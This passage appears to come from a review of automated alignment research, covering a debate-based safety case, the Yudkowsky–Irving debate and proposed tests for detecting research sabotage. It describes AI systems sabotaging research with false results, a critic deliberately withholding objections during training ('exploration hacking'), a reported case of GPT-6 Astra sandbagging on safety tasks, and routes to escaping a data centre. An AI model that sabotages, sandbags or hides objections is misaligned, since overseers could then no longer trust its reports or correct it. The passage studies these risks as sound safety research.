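The best methods also worked on a benchmark that Claude hadn't used to develop them, in simulated conversations designed to expose misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods were better repairs than the program patches that passed a model's own tests and then failed the hidden ones. Anthropic found that giving Claude people's ideas as a starting point didn't improve its results.

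However, all these checks looked for kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already knew how to measure. The team describes its benchmarks as only proxies for how a model would behave in use, and it didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. It checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have damaged other abilities. The team also cautions, citing Bowkis and colleagues' paper, that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

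The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Anthropic's researchers chose the targets and Claude found ways to reach them, whereas Bowkis and colleagues ask whether reaching such targets would mean a system was safe. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls problems like Anthropic's "number-go-up tasks" and proposes delegating them to AI, which would give people more time to decide which numbers are worth improving and to interpret surprising results. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start designing the measures as well. A flaw in one of those measures would then affect all later research that tried to improve the score.

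### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for a system that does AI research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is that the system might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results.

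The company would use debate to train the system to be honest, and would keep training it while it was in use. One copy would answer developers' questions but couldn't run code. Another would do research in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and send back something like a research paper. The developers would then reset the data centre, which would limit the system's ability to carry out a plan over several sessions.

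The argument needs four claims. The table gives each one, with an assessment of what a counterexample test could add.

| Claim | What a critic could test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies. | Whether a newly trained critic can beat the finished proposer | The new critic may have trained badly or held back its best objections. |
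| Debaters using those strategies rarely make mistakes. | The mathematical theory, and answers to questions whose solutions are known | People may misjudge the questions that have no known answer. |
| Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit during use. | Samples of the system's new work | The judge may approve the same errors in training and in the samples. |
| The setting can tolerate that many errors. | Ways to escape the data centre or do great harm with one false result | Nobody may have thought of the most dangerous way. |

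A critic can refute any of these claims with one good counterexample. It can best support the mathematical part of the second claim, because other people can check a proof and the objections to it. This is how researchers found the error in the first version of the theorem about prover-estimator debate. But the theorem assumes that human judgements are good enough, and whether they are isn't a mathematical question.

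The first claim is harder to support. A debater might avoid certain arguments during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. For example, a critic might know a good objection to a safety claim but never raise it because it doesn't want people to learn of the objection. The claim would then survive every round, and the judge couldn't tell this critic from one that had found no fault.

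Buhl and colleagues suggest training a critic further against a proposer that no longer changes. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that the proposer was already doing its best. But as with the Go programs, a critic that got stuck in training could make a weak proposer look strong, and so could one that deliberately held back. According to frmsaul, OpenAI has already caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking, where a model deliberately holds back during training, and they strongly expect that doing so will require new methods for examining the inside of a model.

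### How many errors can the setting tolerate?

The fourth claim requires a *low-stakes* setting, in which a few bad decisions can do little damage. More precisely, the greatest possible loss from one decision, multiplied by the delay before the next round of training, must be small compared with everything at stake. If the training objective is perfect, the bound on the total loss grows with the square root of the length of use. Using the system for four times as long would double that bound, so the bound on the average loss would halve.

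Routine research can plausibly meet this condition. If a system produces 1,000 results and 1% are wrong, most of the ten errors will probably only waste some time. But a wrong conclusion that the next system is safe to release can do great harm. A company that acted on that conclusion would no longer be in a low-stakes setting, even if the system that produced it worked in a secure data centre. Buhl and colleagues offer some ideas for extending their argument to high-stakes decisions, but their main guarantee limits how often errors occur, and the assessment that worries Bowkis and colleagues is a single decision.

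Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch. They suggest combining it with other arguments, such as evidence from experiments or from the model's internals. Combining arguments would help if they had different weaknesses, but it adds little if they share the same weakness, as the ten reassuring papers show.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly. Engineers in other safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards, but alignment researchers have tended to use it to justify a system that developers have already built. Critics can contribute more under the older practice because their objections can change the system while it is being designed. Once it is finished, their objections mostly add to the reasons for delay.

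### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was warning about superintelligent AI long before language models existed. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they first took turns stating beliefs, and the listener raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky opened by claiming that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align a superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

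Yudkowsky's claim was about institutions, so refuting it would require an institution to adopt a better protocol, run it properly and act on unwelcome results.

Irving disagrees despite lacking confidence in existing methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that nobody can currently prove, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that any of the scalable oversight methods in use would keep working for a superintelligence. He thinks the AI companies' mixture of oversight, monitoring and character training could succeed, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that it will. He and Yudkowsky therefore seem closer on the adequacy of current methods than their raised hands suggest.

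Irving expects a sudden change once models pass human ability, because people will no longer understand what the models are doing well enough to supervise them. Everything researchers have learned so far comes from models below that level. He is also wary of assuming that good behaviour will carry over to new situations. When he worked at DeepMind, a model called Sparrow had learned fairly well not to give racist answers to factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry, it would readily write racist poems. Irving says he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed about this in about 2018, when Amodei expected good behaviour to generalise as models grew.

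Irving's main concern about what a critic can expose is a model that is good at finding evidence for a false claim and bad at finding the stronger evidence against it. A critic with the same abilities can't find that stronger evidence either, so the false claim goes unrefuted. This is a more general form of the obfuscated argument, and Irving says researchers still have no good solution.

He also thinks today's experiments reveal little about debates between much stronger models. People can argue for hours and make hundreds of points, but models' arguments break down after a couple of turns. This may partly explain why Elasky and colleagues found that speeches after the critic's first objection hardly changed the verdict. If so, longer debates could become more useful as models improve, though they would also give a dishonest debater more room to hide an error.

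### Where other researchers put their hopes

Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit that plans to use large numbers of AI agents for alignment research. Its founders want to test ideas with both mathematics and experiments, so that each can expose false progress that the other misses. They think proofs are the better filter, but their proofs will be about simplified models of training, so they would still want experimental evidence. They aren't confident that automated research will succeed in time, partly because of the concerns Bowkis and colleagues raise.

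*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is more reassuring about the models of its time, which people could still understand by reading their work. Reviewers needed help mostly because there was so much to read. The essay predicts that human review will fail once a system is smarter than its supervisors, because they will miss problems that are too subtle or complex. That suggests using critics now to save reviewers' time, while people can still check a good sample of the objections.

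Paul Christiano, who with Irving and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives each current approach, used alone, at most a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under human control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves. People would then have to decide whether to trust that solution, the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe.

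### How could researchers test the method?

There is very little direct evidence on using debate to check safety research. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found debate little or no better than a single judge at checking such research for deliberate errors.

Experiments need a way to tell whether the judge was right, even if the method is meant for questions nobody can answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. One is to give non-experts a task that experts can judge reliably, and see whether a critic brings the non-experts' verdicts closer to the experts'. The other is to use research completed after a model's training data ends, so that the researchers know the results but the model wasn't trained on them.

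They also propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with its own agents. To test the problem of the ten papers directly, the first team could give every paper the same false assumption but make each one otherwise sound. Some judges would work alone, some would read one critique of each paper, and others would have a critic that could question the whole collection. If only the last group became less confident, that would show a critic needs to see all the evidence together.

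To make large collections of research easier to review, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one agent write a few new pieces of research that capture what the collection contains. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from these alone, and the first agent would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. Reviewers would have much less to read, but because the score rewards agreement with the original papers, the highest-scoring summary would repeat any mistake those papers shared.
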